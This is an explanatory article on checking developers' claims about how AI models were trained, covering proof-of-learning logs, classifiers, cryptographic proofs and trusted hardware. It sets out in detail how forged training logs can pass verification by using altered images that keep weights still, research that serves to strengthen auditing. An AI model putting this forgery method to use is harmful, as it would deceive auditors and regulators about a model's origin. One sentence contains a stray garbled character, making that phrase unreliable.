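# Why software-only verification of AI training can be fooled

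## What verifying a training run means, and which methods use software alone

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claims about what computation it ran to produce a model, when it ran it, and on what data. A finished model is a very long list of numbers, and an outsider cannot tell how they were produced just by looking at them. Since 2021, researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence that a developer could supply with the model, and other researchers have found ways to fake some of them.

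A dispute from July 2025 illustrates the problem. A group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub that linked a Huawei language model, Pangu Pro MoE, to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. According to The Decoder, the group pointed to strong similarities between the two models, especially in the distribution of their attention parameters (the numbers that govern how a language model relates the words of a text to one another). Huawei's laboratory denied the charge, saying it had developed and trained the model independently and had not continued the training of another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The similarities are suggestive, but neither they nor the denial provide a record of the training.

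Suppose two firms hold the same model, both claim to have trained it, and each gives a neutral examiner a log of its training run. The logs record different training steps but end at the same model. This difference alone doesn't show that either firm is lying, because many different sequences of steps can produce the same model. The examiner reruns parts of each log on its own computers, and both logs pass, even though at least one firm is lying.

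Researchers call each firm a *prover*, the party that makes a claim about how a model was made. The examiner is the *verifier*, who checks the claim without trusting the prover. An *attestation* is the evidence about a model, dataset or computation that passes between them.

### What happens in a training run

A neural network uses adjustable numbers called *weights* to turn inputs into outputs. The developer usually sets them to random values at the start of training. Training also needs a *loss*, a single number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the right answers.

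Training then proceeds in *steps*. In each step the program draws a *batch*, a small random selection of the training examples, and computes the average loss on it. It also computes the *gradient*, which gives for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Then it moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction. This procedure is *stochastic gradient descent*, "stochastic" because chance picks the batches. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the update in a form equivalent to this:

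Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wᵢ₋₁)

Here Wᵢ stands for all the weights after step i, L for the average loss on that step's batch, and ∇L for the gradient of L. The *learning rate* η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. If a weight is 0.80, its gradient is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new weight is 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.75.

An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data. A dataset of 50,000 examples in batches of 100 gives 500 steps per epoch, so 200 epochs take 100,000 steps. Developers commonly save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training.

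Because training starts from random weights and uses random batches, a verifier cannot check a run simply by training the model again and comparing the results. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) points out that two runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different, equally valid models, so the verifier has no single correct result to compare against. But a few steps from a saved checkpoint, with a known sequence of batches, give the same result each time, apart from small rounding differences.

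### Four claims that sound like one

"We trained this model" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

Verifying a training run can mean checking that the computation took place, that is, that someone correctly ran the steps leading from some starting weights to the final ones. Jia and colleagues set out to establish this, so they define a *spoof* as evidence that passes verification but took less computation to produce than honest training would.

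A firm in an ownership dispute also wants to show that it did the computation itself, and did it first. A log alone cannot prove this, because a rival could obtain a copy and submit it as its own. Jia and colleagues therefore have the prover encrypt the log so that only the verifier can read it. The prover then signs the encrypted log and publishes it with a timestamp or in a public ledger. This establishes who published first, but it does not fully settle who owns the model, because a thief who takes a finished model and trains it for a few more steps can publish a genuine log of those steps.

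Verification can also cover the training data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes checking that a given sample was used in training from checking that it was not, partly out of concern about test-set contamination, where a developer trains a model on the questions that others will use to grade it. Absence seems harder to prove. One authentic record of one batch is enough to show that a document was in the training data, but showing that it was not requires a record of every update, with no undeclared updates in between.

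The last claim concerns the make-up of the data as a whole. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, study how a prover can support claims such as "women make up half of the people in our training set" without showing anyone the records. Such a claim depends on the previous one, because proof that a dataset has the right proportions is useless if the prover trained on a different dataset. The cryptographic version of their scheme therefore checks both that the data have the property and that the model was trained on those data. A mismatch can arise even when the developer is honest, because developers normally clean and reformat their data before training. Asokan, in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, notes that the preprocessed data may then differ from the data whose proportions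 were attested.

Which of these claims matters depends on who the verifier is. In an ownership dispute, a court or other legal body mainly needs to know who trained the model first. That doesn't matter in outsourced training, where a model's owner spreads the work over other people's computers and wants to know that the updates they send back are correct. Either faulty hardware or malice can corrupt an update. Scientists have a related interest, because a claim that a new method beats an old one means little if the researchers trained on extra data without disclosing it.

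Regulators ask mostly about the makeup of the data. Duddu and colleagues cite a draft of the US Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require operators of automated decision systems to track how representative their datasets are. They also cite the European Parliament's proposed AI Act, under which datasets "shall have the appropriate statistical properties" for the people on whom a high-risk system will be used. Neither text specified a technical way to check compliance. The simple way is to show the regulator the data, but the data may be medical records or the company's most valuable asset.

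A trusted intermediary can verify some claims about a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, lets developers send in a model, computes certain metrics on it and signs the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LAMINATOR* that the intermediary cannot vouch for a dataset that the developer will not disclose, or confirm that the developer used a particular training method.

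### When a verifier gets it wrong

A verifier accepts or rejects, and the claim in front of it is true or false, which makes four possible outcomes.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | True acceptance | False rejection |
| **Claim is false** | False acceptance | True rejection |

The *false acceptance rate* (FAR) is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts, and the *false rejection rate* (FRR) is the share of true claims that it rejects. If a verifier accepts 95 of 100 true claims and 20 of 100 false ones, its FRR is 5% and its FAR is 20%. Some papers instead use the term "false positive", which can mean either error. In *SciCheck*, a false positive is an honest run that the verifier rejects. Duddu and colleagues treat a model with the required property as the positive case, so a false positive in their setting would be a wrong acceptance.

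The chance that an accepted claim is false depends on the share of provers who cheat as well as on the two error rates. In the example, the verifier accepted 115 claims, of which 20, or about 17%, were false. If 1,000 honest provers and 50 dishonest ones faced the same verifier, it would accept 950 true claims and 10 false ones, so only about 1% of the accepted claims would be false. A verifier with mediocre error rates may therefore do well enough where cheating is rare, but cheating probably won't be rare where provers benefit from it.

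Nguyen and colleagues observe that a stricter check catches more cheats but also rejects more honest provers, so lowering one rate raises the other. Quoting one rate alone is therefore nearly meaningless, since a verifier that rejects everybody has a FAR of zero.

The discussion so far has not covered provers who manipulate the evidence. Duddu and colleagues account for them by separating two requirements. A method is *effective* if its false acceptance and false rejection rates are acceptably low when provers do not manipulate the evidence. It is *robust* if its false acceptance rate stays low when they do. Robustness concerns only false acceptances, presumably because a prover who tampers with evidence is trying to get accepted. A method can be effective without being robust if somebody who studies how it works can build a bad model that passes.

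### Four families of methods

The proposals differ in what the prover hands over and in what the verifier has to take on trust.

With a *re-run log*, the prover saves checkpoints and a record of the batches during training, and the verifier repeats some stretches of training to check whether they produce the same weights. The prover trains as usual, apart from keeping these extra records. Methods of this kind are based on *proof of learning* (PoL), a scheme by Jia and colleagues.

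*ML-based attestation* (ML for machine learning) needs no records from the training run. The prover hands over the finished model, and the verifier uses a classifier it has trained to infer from the weights whether the training data had the required property. The technique began as a privacy attack, in which an outsider with access to a model infers something about its confidential training data. Duddu and colleagues saw that the same inference could help a prover who wants to show that its data had the required property. Attackers rarely see a model's weights, but a prover who needs the verifier's approval has a reason to share them.

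*Cryptographic proofs* use mathematics instead of re-running or guessing. The prover first publishes a *commitment*, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the data without revealing them. A zero-knowledge proof of training, as *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) defines it, then shows that the prover trained the model correctly on the committed dataset, without disclosing anything more about either. *ZKBoost* (2026) constructs such a proof for a method that builds models out of decision trees, and states three guarantees. An honest prover can always produce a valid proof, anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated procedure yields the model, and the proof reveals nothing beyond the commitments.

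A proof of this kind covers the computation and the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a two-stage design for checking claims about what the data contains. The prover first commits to the data and the model and proves that training on the data produced the model. Auditors can later request the value of any function of the committed data and model, each time with a new proof. *Multi-party computation* is a different cryptographic method, in which several computers jointly carry out a calculation on data that none of them can read.

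The remaining family of methods uses *trusted hardware*. The prover runs the training, or the measurement of the data, inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that can sign statements about the code it ran. Asokan suggests thinking of the result as a certificate that something came from software with a certain fingerprint. The certificate is reliable only if the key used to sign it stays secret. The part of the prover's machine that holds this key and signs with it is the *root of trust*, which the verifier must trust for the rest of the evidence to count. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that software cannot easily take over this role because the root of trust needs some hardware support to store and use the key securely.

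Three of these four families, re-run logs, ML-based attestation and cryptographic proofs, use software alone. The criticism that software-only verification is fragile applies to re-run logs and ML-based attestation, but not to cryptographic proofs. In *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, Duddu classes both ML-based and cryptographic methods as software but objects to them on different grounds. He计 the ML-based methods "neither effective nor robust", while his objection to the cryptographic ones is that they are too slow and cover too few kinds of claim, which has nothing to do with forgery.

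Authors disagree on whether those are two families or one. Duddu's and Asokan's slides list proof of learning as an ML-based mechanism, and *LAMINATOR* discusses it under "ML-based auditing". Jia and colleagues instead describe their own scheme as re-execution, derived from proof of work (where a computer shows that it has spent effort on a puzzle) and from the verification of outsourced computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) likewise treats it as evidence from the course of training. Jia and colleagues' description seems better, since the verifier repeats a calculation and measures a distance, without using a trained classifier.

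Recent systems combine several methods. *SciCheck* screens each run by using a learned model to assess its gradient statistics, then re-runs randomly chosen stretches. *Training Witnesses* combines a log, cryptographic fingerprints and occasional re-runs. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Duddu and colleagues use a classifier first and fall back on cryptography for doubtful cases.

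The labels matter because evidence against one method mostly does not carry over to the other. Re-running a log can fail because the verifier allows too much numerical error or repeats the wrong steps. A classifier has neither weakness, but it can fail because the weights hold too faint a trace of the data or because the prover has altered the weights. Duddu's slides cite two papers for "neither effective nor robust", but both papers attack proof of learning, so the verdict on classifiers has to rest on other experiments.

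## Proof of learning: keeping a log of training and re-running parts of it

Training produces a long series of intermediate weights that normally only the trainer has seen. A thief who copies the finished model gets only the last set. Jia and colleagues built proof of learning on this difference. If a prover can produce the earlier weights, and the verifier can get from each set to the next by running the stated training steps, then the prover probably did the training. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), a shorter account for general readers, compares this to owning a car. The car's owner is whoever paid for it, and the trainer of a model has likewise used computing power to produce it.

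The scheme has to meet two conditions on cost:

E[C_V] ≤ E[C_T] and E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A]

Here C_T is the amount of resources needed to train the model and log the run, C_V the amount needed to check the log, and C_A the amount needed to forge one. E denotes the average, since chance affects all three. On average, checking must therefore take no more resources than training, and forging must take at least as many as training.

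In proof of learning, the verifier checks a training step by performing it again. Checking a step therefore takes as long as performing it, whereas a proof-of-work puzzle is slow to solve but quick to check. The only way for the verifier to save effort is to re-run only some of the steps.

### What the prover records

The prover's log has four parts:

- checkpoints, saved once every k steps, where k is the *checkpointing interval*
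- for every step, the index numbers of the training examples in its batch
- for every step, a cryptographic fingerprint (a *hash*) of those examples
- the settings, such as the learning rate, the loss function, the model's architecture and the *optimizer* (the particular variant of gradient descent).

The log contains a checkpoint only every k steps, but it must record the batches and settings for every step, because the verifier has to repeat all k steps between one checkpoint and the next.

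A prover with confidential data can publish the log with hashes in place of the data. If a dispute arises, the prover hands over the examples the verifier asks for, and the verifier compares them with the hashes. Jia and colleagues added the hashes as a precaution against a prover who publishes a log of invented checkpoints and then looks for data that would reproduce them. At the end of training, the prover encrypts, signs and timestamps the whole log, mainly as evidence of having been first.

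The verifier takes the settings from the log, and Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) concede in *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* that the protocol cannot confirm those settings are correct. The original scheme accepts only training algorithms from a known list. This prevents a forger from using an invented update rule, but the prover still chooses numbers like the learning rate.

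### Checking the starting weights

The verifier confirms the prover's signature, decrypts the log and checks the first checkpoint. Without that last check, a thief could start the log at a stolen model.

Developers usually draw the starting weights of each layer from a known distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on the size of the layer. The verifier checks each layer's starting weights with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*, a standard way to judge whether a set of numbers plausibly came from a given distribution. At each value, the test compares the share of weights below that value with the share the distribution predicts. The verifier converts the largest gap into a *p-value*, the chance that weights drawn from that distribution would give a gap at least that large. If any layer's p-value is below 0.01, the verifier rejects the log.

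Jia and colleagues measured how quickly training makes weights fail this test. They used residual networks (ResNets), a common design for recognising images. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in 10 classes, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has as many images in 100 classes. The weights of ResNet-20 failed after 7 steps on average, give or take about 4, and those of ResNet-50 after a single step. By then the two models classified 10.5% and 1.1% of images correctly, when guessing would get 10% and 1%. A thief therefore can't present even a barely trained model as untrained without altering its weights. But the test checks only which values occur in a layer, not where they occur, so a forger can pass it by drawing random values as an honest trainer would and then rearranging them.

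The test may also be too strict with honest provers. Rejecting a log when any layer's p-value falls below 0.01 gives each layer a 1% chance of failing by bad luck, and in a network of 20 layers the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Jia and colleagues suggest correcting for the number of tests only if the layers' starting weights are not independent, but the problem exists for independent layers too. An easy fix is for the verifier to lower the threshold, or for the prover to test the starting weights before training and draw new ones if they fail.

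### When training starts from an existing model

Many developers start with a model that already does something similar, rather than with random weights, and train it further, which saves time and often gives better results. These starting weights would fail the test. The verifier can't simply make an exception, because a thief with a genuine log of a few extra training steps could then claim that the stolen weights came from a lucky random initialization.

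Jia and colleagues solve this with a *chain of trust*. A log that begins from an existing model must come with an earlier log showing how that model was trained. If that log also begins from an existing model, it needs an earlier log too, and so on until the chain reaches random weights. The verifier records which logs it has accepted, so it doesn't have to recheck a popular starting model for every developer who uses it.

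The chance that the verifier accepts a whole chain of logs is the product of the chances that it accepts each log. If an honest log passes 95% of the time, a chain of four passes only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method where developers have built a long series of models, each on top of the last. A more immediate problem is that a developer who starts from a downloaded model whose makers kept no log cannot complete the chain, even if the later training was honest.

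### Re-running part of each epoch

Once the starting weights have passed, the verifier goes through the log epoch by epoch. It treats each checkpoint as a point in space with one coordinate per weight and computes the distance from each checkpoint to the next. It then re-runs the training steps that produced the Q largest distances in the epoch, where Q is a number fixed beforehand.

Suppose that k is 100, that Q is 1, and that an epoch has checkpoints at steps 0, 100, 200 and 300. If the distances between them are 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5, the verifier selects the stretch from step 200 to step 300. It loads the checkpoint from step 200, obtains the 100 batches that the log lists for this stretch and checks them against their hashes. It then performs the 100 steps with the logged settings and compares its own result with the checkpoint that the prover saved at step 300. The stretch passes if

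d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where Wₜ₊ₖ is the prover's checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ is the verifier's result and d is the distance between them, the *reproduction error*. The *tolerance* δ is the largest error the verifier accepts. If one stretch fails, the verifier rejects the entire log.

The verifier needs a tolerance, δ, because different processors and software libraries round numbers differently, and even the same ones don't always round the same way twice. A good δ is larger than any error an honest prover would cause and much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. Errors accumulate from step to step, so the verifier starts each stretch from a logged checkpoint instead of re-running everything from the beginning. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that a distance reduces a very large set of weights to one number,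 so several different checkpoints may fall within the tolerance.

The verifier chooses the stretches where the weights moved the largest distances because honest steps tend to be small, since a step that is too big overshoots its target weights. A forger who wants to save work has to move the weights just as far in fewer steps or make a jump somewhere, and either should show up as an unusually large distance. But this rule also lets a prover work out in advance which stretches the verifier will select.

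A log with many checks also gives an honest prover many chances to fail. Jia and colleagues write the chance of acceptance as a product over all the checks. With one check in each of 200 epochs, a prover who has a 99.9% chance of passing each check has only about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of passing them all. The verifier therefore has to set δ by the largest error that honest training produces, because setting it by the typical error would reject too many honest logs.

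### What the log and the checks cost

The batches in these experiments held 128 images, so each epoch took S = 390 steps and the full E = 200 epochs took 78,000. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, according to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a second paper by largely the same team. At the usual four bytes per weight, one checkpoint takes up about 1.08 megabytes.

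The number of checkpoints is E × S / k. The verifier repeats Q × k of the S steps in each epoch, so the share of training it repeats is Q × k / S. The figures below assume one check per epoch (Q = 1).

| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps the verifier repeats | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 200 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 780 | 842 MB | 20,000 | 26% |
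| 390 | 200 | 216 MB | 78,000 | 100% |

The last row shows the setting that requires the least extra storage from the prover. Developers commonly save a checkpoint after every epoch anyway, so Jia and colleagues count the extra storage as zero. But each epoch then contains only one stretch, which is automatically the largest, so the verifier has to repeat all of the training. This still meets the condition that checking should take no more computation than training, but it saves the verifier nothing.

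No choice of k keeps both the prover's storage and the verifier's computation low. The number of checkpoints multiplied by the share of training that the verifier repeats is always E × Q, which is 200 in the table, so a prover who cuts storage to a tenth makes the verifier repeat ten times as much training. An intermediate choice such as k = 10 would need 8.4 gigabytes of storage and have the verifier repeat 2.6% of training.

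Running more checks per epoch also quickly increases the computation needed. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) note in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that Q can be no larger than the number of stretches in an epoch. With k = 100 that is 3, and a verifier who checks all 3 repeats 77% of training. Their honest run of ResNet-20 at this interval took 4,607 seconds, or about 77 minutes, so one check per epoch would take roughly 20 minutes on the same equipment. That is manageable, but repeating the same share of a training run that took months would be a heavy burden.

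The storage figures in the table are also low, because the program that Jia and colleagues released saves the optimizer's state along with the weights. The verifier needs that state to resume training correctly. For the optimizer they used, it includes a running average of past gradients, with one number for every weight, so it roughly doubles the size of a checkpoint. Storing the weights at half precision, as they suggest, halves the space the weights take, with little added error. For a model with a billion weights, one checkpoint without the optimizer state would take 4 gigabytes, and 780 would take about 3 terabytes.

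If the prover kept only hashes of the checkpoints, the verifier could not tell a rounding error from a forgery, because the verifier's weights always differ slightly from the prover's, and slightly different weights have completely different hashes. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2026 version of the idea. The prover publishes one hash for all of an epoch's checkpoints, the verifier then picks stretches of training at random, and the prover keeps the actual weights only for those stretches.

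A prover with confidential data pays a further price. Each epoch shuffles the data anew, so the verifier sees different examples each time, even if it re-runs only a little. Jia and colleagues calculate the expected share of the dataset that the verifier will have seen by the end as

1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

With k = 1 and one check per epoch, this comes to 40%, or about 20,000 of the 50,000 images, although the verifier has repeated only 0.26% of training. With k = 100, it is almost 100%. Hashing the data therefore delays disclosure but does little to reduce it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the two parties could use multi-party computation to keep the data hidden, though this would require more computation.

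Fang and colleagues say the verifier should choose k, so that a forger cannot pick a convenient value. This works if a company is paying others to train its model, since the company can state its terms in advance. In an ownership dispute, the verifier is a court or an arbitrator that may get involved years after training ended, when it is too late to choose which checkpoints to save. A general rule would have to fix k beforehand. Jia and colleagues similarly suggest that the law could prescribe δ and Q.

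### What a forger knows and might try

Jia and colleagues assume a fairly strong forger in their *threat model*, the set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The forger has the finished model and the full training dataset, can change the dataset, and knows the model's architecture, loss function, optimizer and other settings. The forger lacks the random elements of the original run: the starting weights, the order of the batches, the seeds of the random number generators and the rounding noise of the hardware. The threat model also assumes that the verifier is honest.

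Within this setting they distinguish four kinds of spoof:

- A *retraining-based* spoof recreates the original log exactly.
- A *stochastic* spoof is a different log that ends at the same model, and every step in it is genuine.
- A *structurally correct* spoof has the right format and passes the checks, but contains at least one step that training could not have produced.
- A *distillation-based* spoof is a genuine log for a slightly altered model that performs as well as the original.

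A thief's log counts as a spoof only if producing it took less computation than the owner used for training.

The structurally correct spoof works only if the verifier makes a mistake, since re-running every step with a perfect tolerance would expose it. The stochastic spoof would pass even that check. Ruling it out requires showing that there is no way to find a genuine training path to an existing model with little computation. Fang and colleagues call this *cheapness*, list it among the assumptions the scheme needs, and regard it as an open problem in learning theory. They add that simple models whose loss has a single lowest point are different. Everyone who trains such a model to the end on the same data arrives at the same weights, so a rival can reach the owner's exact model honestly. Deep networks have many low points, and independent runs end at weights that are far apart.

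### Why forging a log was supposed to cost as much as training

The security argument rests on four premises: noise in training makes the original path practically impossible to recreate; undoing a training step takes at least as much computation as performing one; a forger must build a log either forwards, by training, or backwards, by undoing training; and the verifier's checks catch any log built another way. If all four are true, a forger cannot save much computation. Some of the premises are better supported than others, and Fang and colleagues, several of whom designed the scheme, later wrote that a formal analysis of its security had not been possible in the original paper.

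The premise about noise has a theorem behind it. Jia and colleagues add a noise term to the usual training step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

where zₜ is the small random error that hardware and software introduce at step t. They then ask how the *entropy* of the path grows. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and n bits correspond to 2ⁿ equally likely possibilities. Each step adds the same amount of new uncertainty, so the entropy grows in proportion to the number of steps and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. If every step added just one bit, there would be 2⁷⁸'⁰⁰⁰ possible paths through the ResNet-20 run.

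The proof assumes that the noise at each step is independent and follows the same distribution. Fang and colleagues call this an oversimplification when the verifier uses it to set a single tolerance. However, the conclusion doesn't depend much on these assumptions. When Jia and colleagues repeated the whole CIFAR-10 run with the same starting weights and batches, the resulting model was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be.

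They also mention that newer random number generators might remove most of the noise, which they would welcome because it would make checking easier. But this would also remove the basis of the theorem. The forger would still not know the starting weights or the order of the batches, and 50,000 images can be ordered in too many ways for the forger to realistically guess the right one. So the premise would probably still hold, though for a different reason. Its main limitation is that it rules out only the retraining-based spoof, and a forger doesn't need to recreate the original path if another one will pass.

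For the cost of undoing a step there is an argument and some experiments, but no proof. To go backwards from Wₜ, the forger has to find earlier weights Wₜ₋₁ that satisfy

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

The gradient in this equation depends on the weights that the forger is trying to find, and nobody knows a formula that solves the equation for deep networks. The forger has to use a numerical method that repeatedly checks and improves a guess. Each check requires at least one gradient, so it takes at least as much compute as a training step. Undoing 78,000 steps one by one would then take at least as much compute as the original training.

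An attacker could still try to undo training in fewer, larger steps. Jia and colleagues tested this by training LeNet-5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, for 5 epochs and then working backwards for 50 steps at various learning rates, repeating each experiment 35 times. At learning rates above 0.0001 the error grew quickly, so the resulting logs would not have passed. The method also needed at least ten times as many gradient computations as training did. In a separate test, they trained their image classifiers for 50 steps and undid all 50, but the resulting weights did not look like random starting weights. On CIFAR-10 the smallest p-value of any layer was around 10⁻²⁸, and one failing layer is enough for rejection.

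These results are evidence against only the methods Jia and colleagues tried, over stretches of 50 steps. They only conjecture that undoing training by such numerical methods always takes at least as much computation as training.

A second theorem compares the entropy of training forwards with that of working backwards from the final weights. Both directions involve the same noise, but someone working backwards may also be unsure which of several earlier sets of weights led to the present one. The backward path therefore has at least as much entropy as the forward path, and has more if several training paths lead to the same weights. Jia and colleagues think several paths do lead to the same weights in deep networks, but leave the proof to others. The theorem means that a forger is even less likely to recover the owner's original path by working backwards. It doesn't help against a forger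 who is content with any genuine path, and that forger's task may even be easier, since more possible pasts mean more paths that would do.

The premise that the checks catch everything else rests on tests of particular forgeries. The most instructive one splices together two genuine logs. The forger makes one log by training the stolen model for one more epoch, and the other by briefly training a new model from random weights. Placing the new model's log first gives the combined log a proper beginning, and every step in it is real except the jump from the new model to the stolen one. Jia and colleagues built such logs and found that the jump was about as long as the distance between two unrelated models, and far longer than any real step. A verifier who re-runs the largest step of each epoch, 200 steps in all, will find the jump, whereas re-running 200 steps picked at random gives only a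 1 in 390 chance of finding it.

This is good evidence that checking the largest steps works if the forger doesn't plan for it. Jia and colleagues note that a forger who knows Q can use a very high learning rate to make Q genuine steps in each epoch that are larger than the jump. As defenses, they suggest a larger Q, some extra random checks, or testing how well the intermediate models perform.

They also considered a forger who trains a new model while steering it towards the stolen one, by adding a term to the loss that shrinks as the two models get closer. But the log has to include the loss function, and this one contains the final weights of a model that the forger has supposedly not trained yet, so the verifier would reject the log.

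The remaining premise, that a forger must work either forwards or backwards, is an assumption. Jia and colleagues describe these as the two realistic directions for obtaining a sequence of checkpoints, but they offer no theorem or experiment that rules out others. A forger could also write down a plausible series of intermediate weights first, then look for training data that lead from each to the next. The threat model allows this because the forger may change the data.

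They briefly discuss altered data in an appendix, as a way to hide the pull towards the stolen model in the training images instead of in the loss function. They dismiss it because the distance between the forger's current weights and the stolen ones has a gradient of zero with respect to the images, so the forger cannot use gradient descent to work out how to change them. That is true of the weights before a training step, but the weights after the step depend on the images in that step's batch. Zhang and colleagues observe that a forger can compute how a change in the images would alter the updated weights, provided the model's loss is smooth enough to differentiate twice, as it is for most modern models.

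## False logs made with altered training data

A forger can make a false log by altering the training images, a method that Jia and colleagues dismissed too quickly. Zhang and colleagues used it to make logs whose checkpoints no training run had produced. The logs passed verification, and making them took less time than honest training. The method comes from research on *adversarial examples*.

### Images that stop a model from learning

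An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gets it wrong. Changes too small to see can make an image classifier label a cat as a dog. To find them, the attacker holds the model's weights fixed and searches for the noise R that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(X + R, y′) + α‖R‖

X is the original image, y′ is a wrong label, and L is the model's loss when y′ is treated as the correct label. ‖R‖ is the size of the noise, and α sets how heavily the search penalises it.

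Zhang and colleagues replaced the wrong label with the correct one. The search then finds small changes to the image that make the model more confident of the right answer. When the model is nearly certain of the right answer, the gradient is close to zero, so a training step barely moves the weights. On CIFAR-10, at most 20 rounds of this search cut the average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12. A step on the altered images therefore moved the weights less than a twentieth as far as before.

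The comparison with adversarial examples is a little loose, because the model doesn't misclassify anything. Zhang and colleagues also mention a closer comparison, the "unadversarial example", where someone alters an object to make it easier to recognise. For example, a drone operator might repaint a landing pad to help the drone recognise it.

### Why the verifier accepts the log

The forger first invents a series of evenly spaced checkpoints from random-looking starting weights to the stolen model, each within the tolerance δ of the one before. The forger then alters the images in the batches between checkpoints so that training on those images barely changes the weights.

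When the verifier loads the checkpoint Wₜ and performs the k logged steps, the result W′ₜ₊ₖ is still very close to Wₜ. The next logged checkpoint, Wₜ₊ₖ, did not come from those steps, but it is also close to Wₜ. The reproduction error can be no larger than the two distances added together:

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ) + d(Wₜ, Wₜ₊ₖ)

Suppose the tolerance is 0.10, the checkpoints are 0.08 apart and the re-run moves the weights by 0.01. The re-run then ends at most 0.09 from the next checkpoint, so the verifier accepts, although the steps covered at most an eighth of the distance. Re-running every stretch wouldn't expose the forgery, because the verifier starts each one from a logged checkpoint, so the errors don't add up and every stretch passes. The weakness is that the tolerance stays the same however far the weights moved, and altering images is only one way to exploit it.

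The forgery also depends on the prover supplying the data to a verifier who has no independent copy. The hashes in the log don't reveal the changes, because the forger alters the images before hashing them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knew the dataset beforehand could easily catch the changes. They defend their assumption that the verifier doesn't know it with the example of two hospitals that share patient data and train separate models for online diagnosis. One hospital trains a good model and the other claims it. The verifier then receives two logs with slightly different datasets, and has seen neither dataset before.

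This attack is realistic in an ownership dispute but much less so in outsourced training, where the client usually provides the data and can compare the logged images with the originals.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues repeated the original experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. They added ResNet-18 on the 13,000 training images in the first ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The honest models classified 90%, 77% and 71% of test images correctly. All logs had a checkpoint every 100 steps, and the results are averages over five runs with different starting weights.

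They counted a forgery as successful if it had smaller reproduction errors than the honest log and took less time and storage to make. They did not fix a tolerance in advance, since any tolerance that accepts the honest log would also accept a forgery with smaller errors. They measured the errors with four definitions of distance and expressed each error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models.

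The first method failed. It trained a new model honestly for a while, then altered a single batch so that the last training step would jump to the stolen model's weights. On CIFAR-10, forging took about as long as honest training (4,591 seconds against 4,607), and the error, measured by ordinary straight-line distance, was 0.28, against 0.033 for the honest log. The search had to find images that moved the weights to one particular distant point, which is much harder than finding images that leave them unchanged.

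The methods that worked both used images that keep the weights still. One altered each batch separately, and the other altered all 100 batches between two checkpoints together. Each succeeded only if the forged log had a suitable number of steps:

| Data | Steps in honest log | Steps in forged log, batches altered separately | Steps in forged log, batches altered together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
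| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

A false log that is too short has too few checkpoints, so the gaps between them are too wide to pass verification. A 1,000-step log has only ten gaps between the starting weights and the stolen model. A log that is too long takes more time to forge than honest training takes. For CIFAR-100, with batches altered separately, the range of workable log lengths is very narrow.

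Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier can't detect the forgery by demanding a minimum number of steps, because a forged log can be about as long as an honest one. That holds for the ImageNet images, where the longest successful forgery had 89% as many steps as the honest log, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it had only 8% and 5% as many. A verifier who knew roughly how long such models take to train could reasonably doubt a log showing 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 15 epochs, but might then also doubt an honest trainer who was unusually efficient.

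Two further tests made the forgery look more practical. A verifier might compare the two parties' datasets to see whether one is an altered copy of the other. To rule out such a match, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common, made the honest log from one half and forged a log from the other. The forgery still passed. They also forged logs on four kinds of graphics processor. Even the weakest, a Tesla T4, produced a forgery in less time than the strongest, a Tesla V100, needed for the honest log.

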